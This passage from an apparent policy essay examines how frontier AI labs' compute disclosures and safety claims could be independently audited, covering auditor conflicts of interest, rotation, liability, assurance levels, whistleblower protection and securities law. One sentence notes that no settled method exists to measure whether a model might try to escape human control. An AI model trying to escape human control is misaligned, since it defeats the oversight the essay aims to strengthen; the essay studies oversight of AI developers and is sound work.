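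The Transparency Coalition, which advised on some of this legislation, describes the auditors' task as verifying safety protocols and legal compliance, which needn't include checking a FLOP total. And where a law uses a compute threshold to decide which companies it covers, a lab that wrongly puts itself below the threshold avoids the compulsory audit that might have found the mistake. A regulator could close this gap by requiring a much simpler audit, of compute alone, from any company with enough chips to reach the threshold.

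### When the lab pays the auditor

A lab that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. This may make the auditor less willing to press for missing records or to reject a scope that leaves out a data centre the lab doesn't want examined.

The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after fraud at the energy company Enron came to light. But the danger of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's books. It was earning even more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. In 2002, Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned most consulting for audit clients and created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

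Similar conflicts are already visible in AI. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it has named, the consultancy Accenture, also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, will produce work mainly for the company's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Neither relationship proves bias, but a financial auditor with comparable ties would face serious questions about its independence.

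People also move between employers in this small field. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, notes that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and another the state office that receives the labs' incident reports.

Licensing is the mildest remedy. A register like California's can keep out incompetent firms and let the state revoke the licenses of dishonest ones, but it doesn't change who pays the verifiers.

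Rotating auditors is meant to keep them from becoming too close to the people they audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to the Friday drinks and become friends with the people they should criticise. American financial auditors have to change the lead partner after five years, though even one year may be a long time in AI.

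Rotating auditors makes a lab's methods harder to keep secret, because each new team adds people who have seen them. It also requires many auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, which would be hard to do for a whole frontier model. Checking a compute total takes fewer kinds of expert, perhaps an accountant, a cluster engineer and someone who has trained large models. Rotating the individuals every year or so while keeping the same organisation would be a workable compromise.

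If auditors were legally liable, investors or a regulator could bring a claim against one that certified figures carelessly. But few auditors would sign if they were liable for every error, including those caused by a lab deliberately hiding chips. It makes more sense to hold the auditor responsible for the checks it agreed to do, and the lab and its executives responsible for what they told the auditor.

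Having the government appoint the auditor is the strongest remedy because the lab is then no longer the auditor's client. A regulator could charge every large lab a fee, choose the auditor from a licensed list and receive the full report. The lab could object to a person with a conflict of interest but couldn't choose its own auditor. Lifland, whose proposal for verified compute disclosures relies on third-party auditors, would also like them to have government support.

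Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a weaker version, a standards body funded by the labs and modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The body would test models that companies volunteered. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Industry funding doesn't necessarily make a certifier untrustworthy, since FINRA's members fund it too, but brokers can't simply decline to take part, and a federal regulator supervises FINRA. A body with voluntary members and no supervisor would lack both protections.

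METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment, which requires no new law. This does not address the problem of access, and it would be hard to extend to annual audits of every frontier lab, which would need far more people than METR sent to Anthropic.

### Are there standards to audit against?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that auditing is the right goal yet, and worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed way to test it. Companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

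On this view, the field first needs much more evidence. Outside investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses and publishing as much of their data as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate, and readers could judge the evaluators. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict is very hard to assess, and a lab could exploit that by choosing a friendly evaluator.

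The objection is much weaker against a compute total. "We trained this model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP" is a definite claim that can be wrong, and there are two ways to calculate the figure. What's missing is an agreed rule for counting operations. Several groups have already written one, so a regulator would need to choose among them, which requires no new science.

A claim is harder to certify when it involves a judgement about purpose. If a lab promises to use no more than 15% of its compute on capabilities research, an auditor has to decide which experiments belong in that category. Efficiency multipliers, like safety claims, have no agreed baseline or test, so an auditor who certified one today would largely be certifying their own choice of baseline and test.

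Cotra's remedy works better for compute totals than for efficiency multipliers, where it is needed more. A lab would lose little by publishing the chip-hours behind a compute total, and anyone could then redo the sum. But the evidence behind an efficiency multiplier is the lab's method, which the lab will want to redact.

Auditors can be open about how much checking they did even where standards are limited. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't make sense, then report that they found no sign of a material error. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records and give a positive opinion. For the example lab, a limited assurance conclusion might read "we found nothing to suggest that the total is wrong", and a reasonable assurance conclusion might read "in our opinion, the total is within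 10% of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's counting rule".

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a longer scale for AI companies, with four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. This scale would help readers of the audits due under the White House accord, since two labs could otherwise both announce a successful audit after very different amounts of work. Verifying compliance with a legal threshold might need only the lower levels, but verifying a promise to slow down would need something close to the highest, because a lab has strong reasons to break such a promise quietly.

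### Whistleblowers and investors

Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files can be as useless as none. An engineer who set up a hidden training run already knows about it, while an auditor with only electricity bills would have to infer it.

Whether that engineer can speak safely depends on what the lab did wrong. The EU's protection covers reports of AI Act violations, so it should apply to a false compute figure given to the AI Office. California's SB 53 is aimed at employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include someone who schedules jobs on a cluster. More general state law protects employees who report lawbreaking by their employer, but a lab that secretly breaks a voluntary promise may not have broken any law.

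Securities law can fill some of that gap. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and American law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision. The ban extends beyond official filings. If Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model and secretly kept training, investors could argue that the statement was materially false.

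An employee who reported the deception would then have stronger protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act shields employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million, and it bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. For a well-paid engineer with valuable shares, the reward might matter more than the protection.

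A figure in a quarterly or annual report would carry even more weight, because the chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify these reports, and a wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. This is the main attraction of Dean and Larsen's idea of moving compute disclosures into financial reports. Companies don't currently have to state their training compute in these reports. Their auditors do check what they spent on chips and cloud services, and those figures can help set an upper limit on the computing they did.

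But investors' interests don't always match the public's. Shareholders lose money if a lab exaggerates its efficiency, so they have good reason to sue over a multiplier of 3 that turns out to be 1.5. They have much less reason to complain if the lab understates its compute to stay below a legal threshold, unless the regulator finds out and the share price falls. A court might also decide that the difference between 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP was immaterial to investors, even though the European threshold lies between them.

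Promises about the future are harder to enforce than reports about the past. American law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts and plans that come with suitable warnings. A lab that said it intended to keep capabilities research below 15% of its compute next year could probably change its mind without much legal risk. But it could be liable for falsely reporting that the share had been 15% last quarter.
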